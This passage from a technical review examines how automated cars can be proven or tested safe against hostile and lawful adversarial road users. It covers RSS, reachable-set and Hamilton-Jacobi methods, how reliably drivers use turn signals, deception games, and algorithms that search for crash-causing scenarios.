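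Under RSS, a car approaching a blind junction must allow for vehicles hidden behind a building, but it may assume that they are not speeding excessively. It may also assume that no pedestrian will run out from behind a parked car, so the proof does not cover a person who does this on purpose. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the fail-safe method to traffic that the sensors cannot see. Pek's method also adds imaginary road users at the edge of the car's view.

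Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe another gap, which two accomplices could exploit. One stops in the lane, and the other leads the automated car towards the stopped car and swerves away at the last moment. RSS allows the automated car to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from any obstacle. At 25 m/s, with an assumed maximum braking of 8 m/s², it may therefore follow only 30 m behind, although it could need 69 m to stop. If it cannot also swerve, it could hit the stopped car at about 20 m/s. RSS does not clearly make anyone responsible, because the driver who swerved was not in the collision.

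*Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahati, Gibson and Bayen, 2021) uses a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation to look for safe states for an automated car driving between two others. It found some when only the front car was hostile but none when both were, even though the automated car could brake and accelerate harder than they could (2 m/s² against 1.5 m/s²). For example, all three cars might be travelling at the same speed, with 60 m of free space between the front and rear cars. If the front car then brakes and the rear car accelerates, both at 1.5 m/s², that space disappears in about 6 seconds whatever the middle car does.

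The rear driver in this example breaks the law by driving into the car ahead, so a proof limited to lawful behaviour could exclude the case. Lawful drivers could still surround an automated car and gradually slow down together. The car would stop safely but be stuck.

### What caution costs

RSS restricts ordinary following very little. At 25 m/s, it requires a 30 m gap behind a car that might brake at 8 m/s². That is about 1.2 seconds of driving, less than the two-second gap that drivers often learn to keep.

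Repeated cut-ins slow the automated car more. If a car travelling at 25 m/s cuts in 10 m ahead of it, the automated car has to fall back 20 m to restore the safe distance. If this happened every 10 seconds, the automated car would travel 2 m/s slower than the traffic around it. Each time it fell back, it would also leave a 30 m gap for the next driver.

Without the assumption that others leave a safe distance when they merge, the automated car could hardly overtake. Suppose it must stay safe even if a car travelling at 20 m/s in the next lane merges 10 m ahead of it and brakes at 8 m/s². The RSS formula would then limit the automated car to 16.8 m/s, which is slower than the car it is meant to pass.

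To measure how often online verification would intervene in real traffic, Pek recorded a human driver on four drives along a 17 km route in and near Munich, then checked the driver's actions by computer. In the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, the method found no fail-safe manoeuvre for the driver's actions in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%). In those cases, an automated car would have had to use the previous fail-safe manoeuvre.

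| Reason the check failed | Checks | Pek's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The method had no right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| The software failed to find a solution | 14 | False alarm |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

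Pek concludes that the method intervenes rarely and is not expected to make the car overly conservative. The 101 failed checks amount to about one every 12 seconds. They came in clusters (all seven in the last row were from one incident), so there were fewer separate interventions, but a passenger would probably have noticed them. In the longest intervention, a false alarm would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds. More complete traffic rules and better software could remove many of the false alarms.

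The recordings show ordinary traffic. A hostile driver who understood the method could deliberately cause interventions, for example by repeatedly moving to where their car's predicted positions would block every fail-safe manoeuvre.

Pek asked 31 people to compare, in a driving simulator, an ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with one that had the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the safety layer in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. However, a separate module identified for the system which cars were about to cut in, so the study does not show how comfortable the ride would be after an unexpected cut-in.

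None of these proofs guarantees that the car will reach its destination. Under RSS, a stationary car must not start while the situation is dangerous. Under online verification, it remains stopped until it finds a plan with a fail-safe manoeuvre. Someone who stands in front of it can therefore block it indefinitely without invalidating either proof. A safety case should include a separate claim about progress, such as how long the car may remain blocked before a remote operator helps.

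*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* describes a trade-off between how comfortable a fail-safe manoeuvre is and how often the car has to use it. Gentle braking needs more free road, so the car fails its safety check more often.

### Methods that reduce the caution

A less cautious method either makes better use of the same limits on other road users or assumes narrower ones. Making better use of the same limits, for example by letting the car respond to what a pedestrian actually does, preserves the safety guarantee. Assuming narrower limits leaves some movements uncovered, and a hostile driver will look for those.

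*DualShield* combines a planner based on a diffusion model, which generates plans by gradually removing noise, with a safety check that uses precomputed Hamilton-Jacobi values. The check allows for any strategy by the other driver, but only within assumed limits on their steering and acceleration. If a manufacturer set these limits from typical traffic, the check would not cover a driver who brakes unusually hard.

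*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It removes any state that violates a traffic rule or the safe distance, and keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in parallel. This gives the car more freedom to choose an efficient manoeuvre, but the predictions still cover only lawful behaviour by other road users.

Bahati and colleagues used the second approach to find safe states for the car between two others. They assumed that the driver behind followed a standard model of human driving, in which people slow down as the gap ahead shrinks, and let only that driver's reaction time vary. This assumption is reasonable for most drivers, but they warn that such a model will sometimes fail to describe people's behaviour. The assumption also rules out a driver who deliberately accelerates towards the car ahead.

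*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces fixed reachable sets with ones that the car learns as it drives. If the car learns them from how another driver has behaved, a calm driver gets a small set and the car can follow more closely. A hostile driver could exploit this by driving calmly before braking hard. A manufacturer could limit the damage by never letting the learned set shrink below a minimum that includes hard braking, but the car would then have to leave more room behind calm drivers.

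Newer methods also use neural networks to estimate Hamilton-Jacobi values in games too large to solve exactly. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests this on a game described by ten quantities, in which two pursuers cooperate to catch one evader. The game has no roads or traffic rules, but the pursuers resemble accomplices on a motorway. Because the network's values are estimates, they prove safety only if the engineers can also show how large the errors could be. Otherwise, the car might treat a state as safe when two drivers working together could force a collision from it.

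## Doing without the assumption that others signal their intentions

RSS, reachable sets and Hamilton-Jacobi games all assume limits on how other road users can move, and none depends on whether a driver switches on an indicator. However, many automated cars respond to indicators, and engineers use the word "intention" for several different things. A safety case therefore has to state which kind of warning it relies on.

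### Signals, predictions and movement

An explicit signal is something a road user does to announce a movement, such as using an indicator, waving or making eye contact. It is easy to leave out or fake.

A predicted intention is the car's own estimate, for example that the driver alongside will probably change lanes. A prediction model computes this from the driver's position and past movements, and sometimes from their signals.

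A movement cue, such as drifting towards the lane line, is part of the manoeuvre itself. A hostile driver can leave the indicator off but cannot change lanes without moving sideways, and so can only shorten the cue. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide that swerves from the centre at 3 m/s² still takes about 0.75 seconds to reach the marking.

| Method | Explicit signals | Predicted intentions | Movement |
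|---|---|---|---|
| Reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 | No | No | Yes |
| RSS | No | Only to plan an evasive manoeuvre | Yes |
| Reachable sets | No | No, but the method assumes lawful behaviour | Yes |
| Hamilton-Jacobi games | No | No | Yes |
| Learned planners | Yes, if the cameras show them | Yes | Yes |

The reference driver models do not take even brake lights into account. In the United Nations regulation's Japanese model, the driver starts to judge the risk from a car ahead only once that car is braking harder than 5 m/s².

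RSS relies on an assumption about other drivers' conduct instead of their signals. One of its informal rules is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so the automated car must not rely on priority that another driver refuses to give. But *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that proving a rule safe requires assuming that the other vehicles act responsibly.

A learned planner is a neural network that turns camera images and other data into a path, and nobody tells it which cues to use. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 288 difficult simulated encounters with and without working lights on the other vehicles. The lights changed the automated car's path by more than 10 cm in 24.3% of encounters with the planner Alpamayo 1.5 and in 21.5% with openpilot. In most encounters, the lights made no difference to Alpamayo's images. Where they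 did, its path changed two-thirds of the time, by 0.77 m on average. These planners use signals, although a changed path is not necessarily more dangerous.

### How often drivers signal

*Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) measured indicator use on motorways around Gothenburg, Sweden, and collected results from earlier studies.

| Place | Sample | Lane changes with a signal |
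|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg | 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers | 59.9% before starting, 32.9% only afterwards, 7.2% never |
| Ohio | 2,000 lane changes, counted from a car in traffic | 52% |
| Virginia | 16 drivers | 44% |
| Michigan | Drivers in a field trial | About 70% |
| Beijing to Baoding | 12 drivers | About 40%, or 65% when told to signal |
| Shanghai | Cars moving in from adjacent lanes | Under 50% |

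In the Gothenburg data, a lane change counts as starting when the car's sideways speed reaches 0.15 m/s or its side comes within 5 cm of the marking. By that definition, movement was the first or only warning in 40% of lane changes. The true share may be higher, because the drivers knew they were in a test car, Volvo had recruited most of them from its own staff, and 11 professional drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes.

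The Ohio figure comes from Ponziani's *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012). Ponziani also promotes a patented indicator system and so had a reason to emphasise low use, but other studies found similar rates. Safety and Health Magazine's *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving* reports that Ponziani's full sample was about 12,000 vehicles and that drivers failed to signal about a quarter of their turns.

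*Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015) reports almost the same rate for turns. Its 108 drivers did not signal 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns. They were about five times as likely to signal on major and minor roads as on local streets, and 1.5 times as likely when a vehicle was ahead. The study concludes that indicators alone may be too unreliable to predict a driver's path.

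Assuming that others signal would therefore be unsound even if nobody were hostile, and the assumption would fail most often in sudden manoeuvres, when a signal matters most. Jokhio and colleagues cite an analysis of 135 lane changes that led to crashes or near-crashes, in which drivers signalled 85% of planned moves to the left but only 24% of those made suddenly to avoid hitting something ahead.

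A lawful adversary must signal, but Jokhio and colleagues point out that German law requires only that the signal be given "in good time". A driver who signals a fraction of a second before moving across therefore breaks no precise rule, and the automated car gets almost no benefit from the signal.

Pedestrians have no indicators, so engineers use gaze and gestures. A look towards the car suggests that the pedestrian has noticed it, but it doesn't show what they will do next, because someone who expects the car to stop may look at it and then step out. A person can also wave the car on and then cross.

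### What a second of warning is worth

If the Japanese reference driver did respond to indicators, and the driver in the running example indicated one second before the sideways movement became noticeable, the reference driver would start braking 0.15 seconds after that point instead of 1.15.

| What the other car does | Gap needed without warning | Gap needed with one second of warning |
|---|---|---|
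| Holds 20 m/s | 8.8 m | 3.8 m |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² at once | 44 m | 19 m |

If the other car holds its speed, the automated car closes on it at 5 m/s while the driver reacts, so one second of warning saves 5 m. If the other car brakes to a stop, the automated car has to stop too, and each second of delay adds the full 25 m it travels. The signal then saves five times as much distance, but the gap is only 10 m, so the cars still collide.

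The warning does halve the impact speed of that crash, from about 12 to 6 m/s. It also lets the reference driver avoid a crash if the other car brakes at up to about 4.3 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² without a warning. If the other car brakes at 6 m/s², avoiding the crash would take about 1.4 seconds of warning. The driver would also have to start emergency braking before the other car had noticeably moved sideways, which no sensible driver would do because of an indicator.

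Faster reactions can replace most of this benefit. An automated car that responds to sideways movement in 0.3 seconds would gain at most 1.5 m from the signal when the other car holds its speed, unless the automated car started braking before that movement began. Certification can therefore do without signals for this cut-in with little loss, provided the sensors detect the movement promptly.

### Letting signals add caution but never remove it

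Manufacturers do not have to ignore signals completely. They can adopt the rule that a signal may make the vehicle more cautious but never less. Let *m*(*s*) be the space the car leaves when it sees the signal *s*, and *m*(0) the space it leaves when it sees none. The rule is

*m*(*s*) ≥ *m*(0) for every signal *s*.

If *m*(0) is enough for every movement in the adversary set, then *m*(*s*) is too, so the safety claim does not depend on whether the signal is honest.

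Caution towards one road user can create danger for another. If an automated car brakes because a driver alongside indicates, it leaves more room in front but less behind, and an accomplice could be following closely. The rule therefore has to hold for all road users at once. A manufacturer can achieve this by having the car first find plans that are safe without relying on signals, then use signals to help choose among them. The safety layer described by Pek could do this for a learned planner, because it checks plans against reachable sets that take no account of indicators.

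False signals can still slow the automated car down. Suppose it responds to an indicator by braking gently at 2 m/s² for one second. If the other car then cuts in as in the example, the gap is 11 m and the closing speed is 3 m/s, and the reference driver needs only 4.8 m. If the signal was false and the automated car regains its speed at 1 m/s², it loses about 0.12 seconds. A driver could exploit this by indicating continuously, so the automated car should respond once and then wait until the other car starts to move across.

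Britain's official road guidance mostly follows the same rule. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells drivers waiting at a junction not to assume that a vehicle signalling left will turn, and the Hong Kong Transport Department gives cyclists the same advice. The Highway Code also tells drivers not to overtake someone who is indicating right, even if they think the driver forgot to cancel the signal. Another chapter, *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, adds that signalling does not give priority. A competent and careful driver would therefore already treat signals this way.

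The same guidance makes an exception that allows drivers to overtake on the left if the vehicle in front is signalling right and there is room. A hostile driver could signal right, wait for the automated car to draw alongside and then move left. The manufacturer can treat the signal as a legal condition for overtaking and still require enough sideways room in case the signal is false.

Regulation No. 157 also uses indicators. Before an automated car changes lanes, it must assess whether a vehicle two lanes away might move into the same space, considering that vehicle's indicator, its movement and the surrounding traffic. If the system cannot see the indicator, it usually must not start the lane change. This rule is cautious, but the system should not treat an indicator that is visibly off as permission to change lanes, because drivers often don't signal.

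The regulation is less cautious about the automated car's own signals. During an emergency lane change towards a safe stopping place, the system may assume that a driver approaching from behind starts braking immediately if the automated car's indicator has been on for at least 3 seconds and the car has been moving sideways for at least 1 second. Otherwise it must allow a delay of 0.4 or 1.4 seconds. If the other vehicle is approaching 10 m/s faster, it gains 4 or 14 m during those delays, and a hostile driver could ignore the indicator. Japan's proposed marker lamp would signal to others that a car is driving itself, which could help hostile drivers pick out their targets.

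### Testing with signals removed and faked

The rule can be tested by running each scenario three times, changing only the signals:

1. The other road users signal honestly.
2. They make the same movements with no signals.
3. They give false signals, such as indicating without changing lanes, or indicating right and moving left.

Both reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 respond only to movement, so if the movements are the same, they avoid the same collisions in all three runs. The automated car should avoid at least those collisions. It should also never leave less space when it receives a false signal than when it receives none, and the manufacturer should set a limit on how long false signals can delay it.

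Testers could adapt a method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), in which a program edits one thing in the front camera image, keeps the car's other inputs fixed and runs the planner again. Any change in the planned path must come from the edit. The method tests a single moment, whereas a closed-loop test also includes how other road users respond to the changed path.

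The simulator built by Hu, Chang and colleagues allows closed-loop tests, but it removes signals less reliably than it adds them. A separate image-reading model classified brake lights as on 95.0% of the time when they had been switched on, but as off only 75.5% of the time when they had been switched off. In a test with signals removed, roughly one brake light in four might therefore still look lit, and the car could pass by responding to it. Testers should check each edited image before counting the result.

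Recordings of ordinary lane changes with the indicator lights removed are also too easy a test, because drivers who signal have usually planned the manoeuvre, while sudden lane changes often come without a signal. The tests should therefore include abrupt movements.

### Road users who hide what they are

A car that ignores indicators may still rely on predicted intentions, and a hostile person can manipulate those predictions by how they move. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this in simulation with a person crossing the road, who is either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, and the rider at up to 8 m/s in only one. The car does not know which it faces and updates its estimate as the person moves.

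The method extends the Hamilton-Jacobi game by adding the car's beliefs to the state. The value *V*(*x*) becomes *V*(*x*, *b*), where *x* still describes the positions and speeds and *b* is the probability the car assigns to each type. The other person can cause a collision either by moving dangerously or by moving in ways that keep the car uncertain. The car can also act to learn more about the person's type. In one simulation, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement to hide their type. The car steered left, which made the person reveal that they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely in front of them.

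The guarantee depends on the paper's inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, nobody takes an action that only one type could take unless the car already gives that type at least a minimum probability, such as 20%. This is a version of the assumption that others signal their intentions, because it requires people to reveal their type through their movements before they do anything dangerous.

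In a simplified version that a computer could solve accurately, the new method had no failures in 1,000 trials as long as the hypothesis held. A car that always guarded against both types also had none, but it averaged 6.3 seconds to complete the task, compared with 4.7 for the new method. When the person could take actions that the car considered only 5% likely, the new method failed in 3.3% of trials, while the fully guarded car still had no failures.

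The full version, which also hid the person's destination, was too large to solve exactly, so Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials in which the car hit the person or left the road.

| How the other person behaves | Car trusts its likeliest guess | Car ignores unlikely types | Car guards against every type | *Deception Game* |
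|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for a destination, with some randomness | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Deceives, within the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceives, and breaks the hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

The method did far better than the others against a deceiver who kept to the hypothesis. Against one who broke it, the method failed more than four times as often as the car that guarded against every type. That car was safer, but its caution kept it from completing the task in about 84% of trials with either kind of deceiver, mostly because it ran out of time. Its safety failures show the limits of learned policies, since an exact solution that guarded against everything should never fail from a safe starting position. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety when they approximate the solution in this way.

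A manufacturer can use such a method to make the car drive more efficiently, but a lawful adversary has no reason to behave as the inference hypothesis assumes. A safety case that relies on this hypothesis needs evidence of how often people do things to which the car assigned a very low probability. Setting the minimum probability to zero removes the assumption, and the car then guards against every type.

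### Four hard cases

**A pedestrian at the kerb.** Suppose a pedestrian stands a distance *d* to the side of the car's path and can walk into it at speed *p*. If the car responds after *t* seconds and brakes at *b*, it can always either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian gets there, provided that its speed is at most

*v* = 2*b* · (*d*/*p* − *t*).

With *b* = 6 m/s², *t* = 0.5 seconds and a pedestrian who walks at 1.8 m/s, the limit is 14 m/s (50 km/h) at a distance of 3 m and 7.3 m/s at 2 m. At 1 m, it falls to 0.7 m/s, which is slower than walking. Where there is room, the car can therefore move over in its lane instead of relying on a signal from the pedestrian. On a narrow street with people on the pavement, it can make progress only by assuming that they will not step out. The car should slow down if someone moves towards the kerb or looks away, but it should not speed up because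 someone makes eye contact.

At a four-way stop, drivers often settle who goes first with a wave, but an automated car can do without one. If another car waiting 8 m from the point where their paths cross accelerates at 3 m/s², it gets there in 2.3 seconds. An automated car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 4 seconds to travel 16 m and clear the junction, so it cannot be sure of getting across first. It can instead edge forward at 1.5 m/s, because it can stop from that speed within about 1 m. This keeps it safe without signals, but it gets through only if the other drivers eventually let it, and some drivers go ahead of Waymos at stop signs rather than let them through.

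An automated car takes 4 seconds to make an unprotected turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car travelling at 14 m/s covers 56 m in that time, or 72 m if it accelerates at 2 m/s², so the automated car should wait for a gap of 72 m. If the oncoming driver is 30 m away and signals that they will turn off, trusting the signal would save about 2 seconds but risk a crash if the signal is false.

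The automated car can instead rely on the oncoming car having slowed down, because a slower car needs time to speed up again. If the oncoming car has slowed to 5 m/s, a gap of 36 m is enough, and if it has stopped to let the automated car go, 16 m is enough. These figures hold even if the other driver is trying to trick the automated car, as long as the assumed limit on acceleration is right. In heavy traffic where nobody slows down, the automated car may have to wait a long time.

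Predictions can still help the car prepare. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a junction from Waymo's recordings, with a simulated oncoming driver who suddenly turned left. Their car predicted the turn and kept its speed down, while a car that only replanned from the latest predictions crashed. The test covered only one junction, and the researchers set the goals by hand.

Merging into dense, slow traffic depends most on other drivers' cooperation. At 5 m/s, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 3 m to the car ahead if the automated car responds in 0.5 seconds without accelerating and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance to the car behind is about 8.4 m if its driver takes a second to respond, accelerates at up to 1 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². A car 4.5 m long therefore needs a gap of about 16 m to merge.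 Drivers who follow 1.5 seconds apart leave only 7.5 m, so somebody has to make room.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a merging car to find a gap big enough that nobody else has to react, but rejected this because in most societies the car would block traffic. On motorways, Regulation No. 157 allows an automated car to make an approaching driver brake where traffic makes it necessary, but at no more than 3 m/s². The distance between them must never fall below what the automated car travels in one second.

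If the automated car changed lanes at 20 m/s in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s, this rule would require a gap of at least 26 m, compared with the 10 m that the human driver leaves in the running example. The calculation assumes that the driver behind will brake. A hostile driver could accelerate instead, so the automated car should keep checking the gap and return to its original lane if the gap closes.

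The automated car can use its indicator, and Jokhio and colleagues cite research showing that signalling makes other drivers more likely to open a gap. The car can also move towards the lane line and watch whether the driver behind slows down. Limits on its motion can show that it will not start a merge without enough room, but not that other drivers will make room. Any claim about how long merges take therefore has to be based on traffic data, and it could become false if drivers learn to close the gap.

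## Searching for lawful movements that cause a crash

A proof covers a simplified model of traffic that leaves out an automated car's sensors, learned software and brakes. Engineers therefore run the driving software, usually in simulation, against other road users whose movements an algorithm chooses. A single crash can show that a claim in the safety case is false, but finding no crash is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the algorithm may have missed one.

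### What the search controls

The algorithm searches the adversary set *A* for the movement *a* that maximizes *J*(*a*), a score for how badly the tested car does. A simple score is the negative of the smallest gap between the cars, so a closer encounter scores higher.

In the running example, the algorithm could control the gap at which the other car moves in, its speed, when it starts to brake and how hard. Physical limits might cap its braking at 10 m/s². To keep the car's movements lawful, the search would also have to respect the speed limit, solid lines, the duty to indicate and a threshold for braking without a reason, such as the 2 m/s² that Maierhofer and colleagues used.

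These limits can determine whether the search finds a crash. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s² avoids a crash in the 10 m cut-in unless the other car brakes harder than about 6.9 m/s². The search would therefore find a crash if only tyre grip limited the other car's braking, but not if that braking were capped at 2 m/s².

If the algorithm can also choose any gap, it will choose one metre and produce a crash that nobody could avoid. Two recent methods try to prevent this. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains the other road users to create situations that the tested car could physically survive but its planner cannot handle. *SaFeR* (2026) moves the other car closer only while the tested car can still escape, and heavily penalises any step that makes a crash unavoidable.

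The range of useful gaps can be narrow. If the tested car takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 9.6 m to avoid hitting a car that holds 20 m/s. The Japanese reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157 needs 8.8 m. Only gaps between those two figures produce a crash that the reference driver would have avoided. Random tests with gaps from 5 to 50 m would land in that range about once in 56 attempts.

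### Hard limits, penalties and checks afterwards

Many search programs start from a recorded drive and alter one road user's path. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe the usual way of keeping the new path reasonable, which is to combine everything into one score:

score = *w*₁ · danger − *w*₂ · unnatural driving − *w*₃ · map violations,

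where the weights *w* set how much each part matters. They object that a path through a building is invalid, and that a penalty treats it as merely less desirable. The same problem affects traffic rules. If a crash earns 10 points and crossing a solid line costs 3, an unlawful crash scores 7 and beats a lawful near miss worth 5.

SAGE trains a model to prefer any path that respects the map over any path that does not, and to compare danger and realism only within each group. This is stricter than a penalty for violations, but the model can still produce them because it has only learned a preference.

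Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, reject any path that breaks a stated limit. They tested the effect of two groups of limits, with a tested car that simply replayed its recorded drive:

| Limits enforced | Tested car hit | Excessive acceleration | Excessive sideways acceleration | Left the road | Broke a signal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
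| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first row shows the result of checking the limits only after the search. Assuming the percentages are shares of scenarios, at least 58.8% fail the acceleration check, so at most 41.2% can be valid crashes. When the search enforces both groups of limits, at least 59.8% are crashes with none of the listed violations.

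A lawful search needs physical limits as well as traffic rules, because enforcing only the rules made excessive acceleration more common. Even with both, 19.4% of scenarios exceeded the sideways limit, although Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe their limits as hard. An assessor should therefore recheck every reported crash with a separate program.

The last two rows also show that the search misses crashes. It found more with both traffic rules and physical limits (92.4%) than with physical limits alone (84.4%). Adding traffic rules can only remove options, so a perfect search would have found at least as many crashes with physical limits alone.

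Some methods also favour realistic movements. SaFeR considers only the moves that a model of human driving rates as most likely, and SAGE penalises unlikely ones. This helps when developers want typical traffic for training, but it excludes or penalises rare lawful movements, which a hostile driver may choose because the car handles them badly. For a safety case, only rules and physics should limit the search, and realism should only help to describe the results.

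### Searching against a formal safety condition

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) studied a lead driver who tries to make the cars behind hit each other while keeping their own car from being hit. They simulated three following cars, each running a simple adaptive cruise controller, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

They wrote the attacker's aim in temporal logic. In simplified form it is

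**F** (two followers come too close) ∧ **G** (the attacker keeps a safe distance from the car behind),

where **F** means "at some moment" and **G** again means "at every moment". A standard method turns such a formula into a number called its robustness. Here, if *s* is the distance that counts as too close, the robustness is the smaller of

- *s* minus the smallest distance between two followers
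- the smallest distance behind the attacker minus *s*.

A positive number means that the attacker achieved both aims. Suppose *s* is 5 m, two followers come within 6 m of each other, and no car comes closer than 9 m behind the attacker. The two values are −1 and 4, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, −1. The attack failed by 1 m, which is more useful to the algorithm than a record of "no crash" would be.

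Each search then works as follows:

1. The algorithm chooses throttle and brake settings for the attacker at a series of moments.
2. A program joins the settings into a smooth curve, and the simulator runs the encounter.
3. The program calculates the robustness.
4. The algorithm uses all results so far to choose the next settings.

For the last step, the researchers compared two algorithms. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of how robustness depends on the settings and tries the most promising settings. The cross-entropy method, which is based on importance sampling, draws settings at random and gradually shifts towards those that come closest to a crash.

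The researchers varied the following distance from 3 to 15 m and the speed from 20 to 30 m/s, with 100 runs for each combination. When the cars started at a steady speed, Bayesian optimisation found 1,840 crashes and cross-entropy found 869. If the researchers tested every whole metre, each algorithm had 3,900 runs, and Bayesian optimisation caused a crash in 47% of them. The algorithm kept returning to settings that had caused crashes, so this figure does not estimate how often the controller would crash on the road. An earlier version covered a smaller range of conditions and required the attacker to follow a fixed pattern. Its best combination of pattern and algorithm found 246 crashes.

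These attackers had only physical limits, so they could break the law. For example, they could brake as hard as the car allowed for no reason, which the Vienna Convention prohibits. The cruise controller was also easy to attack because it was tested at short distances. At 20 m/s, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 22 m behind a car that might brake at 8 m/s², if the car behind responds in half a second. All the tested distances were 15 m or less, and the attacks succeeded least often at 11 m or more.

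The type of crash still matters for a safety case. The driver who caused the crash was not in the collision, so a crash report would probably describe one following vehicle hitting another.

### Training an adversary with adjustable intensity

Bayesian optimisation produces a fixed sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which can respond to what the tested car does. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a car that chooses at each step whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Their system, ExamPPO, gives it the reward

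sin *α* · disruption + cos *α* · own progress + penalties + collision term.

The angle *α* sets the intensity, from 0° for a driver who only wants to get through to 90° for one who only wants to disrupt. The adversarial car earns disruption points for staying close to the tested car, slowing it down, braking hard near it and blocking its path.

They tested three planners at an intersection without signals. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

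| Intensity | Rule-based planner | Learned planner | Learned planner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 (highest) | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Against the rule-based planner at the highest intensity, the collision rate was 80% on a highway but only 16% where lanes merged. All the reported rates are even-numbered percentages, which would fit 50 runs per cell.

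Guo and colleagues describe the intensity as a continuous control, but the collision term is not continuous. The adversary loses a point for a collision at the two lowest levels and gains one at the other three. That switch probably explains much of the jump between levels 2 and 3 for the first two planners. An assessor who used these levels to grade cars would partly be measuring when the adversary starts being rewarded for crashing.

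Against the learned planner at level 3, ExamPPO caused collisions in 96% of runs. The rate was 42% without its attention mechanism, which helps it focus on the tested car's movements, and 6% for an older method called AdvDQN. However, the table lists 44% for ExamPPO in what appears to be the same test, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

ExamPPO's penalties discourage driving off the road but do not enforce a traffic code. At the highest intensity, the adversary almost stopped in the intersection and blocked the tested car. To keep the adversary lawful, engineers could remove unlawful actions from its choices at each step, for example by disabling hard braking unless there is a reason for it.

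*Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026) applies a similar idea to a manoeuvre closer to lawful obstruction. A car in the next lane tries to stop the tested car from moving in ahead of it, and one setting controls how aggressively it tries. The paper models the encounter as a Stackelberg game. When that car was more aggressive, fewer lane changes succeeded in simulation and the successful ones took longer. The paper therefore measures lost progress, which a search for collisions alone would miss.

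### Several road users acting together

An autonomous vehicle can often avoid one car by changing lanes, unless a second car deliberately blocks the next lane. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, a system that generates such situations in two stages. ScenGE first gives a large language model a description of an ordinary scene, along with traffic regulations, driving-test questions and common types of crash. The model adds one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck, and writes the scene as code for the CARLA simulator.

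In the second stage, a program adds ten background vehicles and finds the four whose movements matter most to the encounter. It adjusts part of each vehicle's path to bring that vehicle closer to the tested car and block the car's view of the dangerous road user, while keeping the motion smooth. Adjusting four vehicles worked best. The collision rate was lower with six than with two, and the researchers suggest that the more chaotic traffic made the tested car drive more cautiously.

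ScenGE and five earlier methods each generated 800 scenarios to test three planners trained by reinforcement learning. The planners' average collision rate was 82.0% with ScenGE and 75.1% with ChatScene, the best of the earlier methods. The headline improvement of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE's rate and the average for all five earlier methods.

ScenGE's main adversary is unlawful because the language model is instructed to break rules. The background vehicles are more relevant to lawful adversaries, because a van that keeps pace in the next lane may not break any precise rule, even if its driver is there to block the autonomous car's view or escape route.

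KG-ASG separates these roles explicitly. A small language model, trained on descriptions of crashes, picks one primary adversary and up to two supporting cars. Another program proposes 32 possible paths for each car. The system discards paths that break its limits, and only the primary adversary may hit the tested car. A similar search without the language model and the rule about who may collide hit the tested car slightly more often (93.0%, against 92.6% for KG-ASG), but in 43.6% of scenarios more than one other car was involved in the collision. Engineers would find it hard to identify the cause of such crashes.

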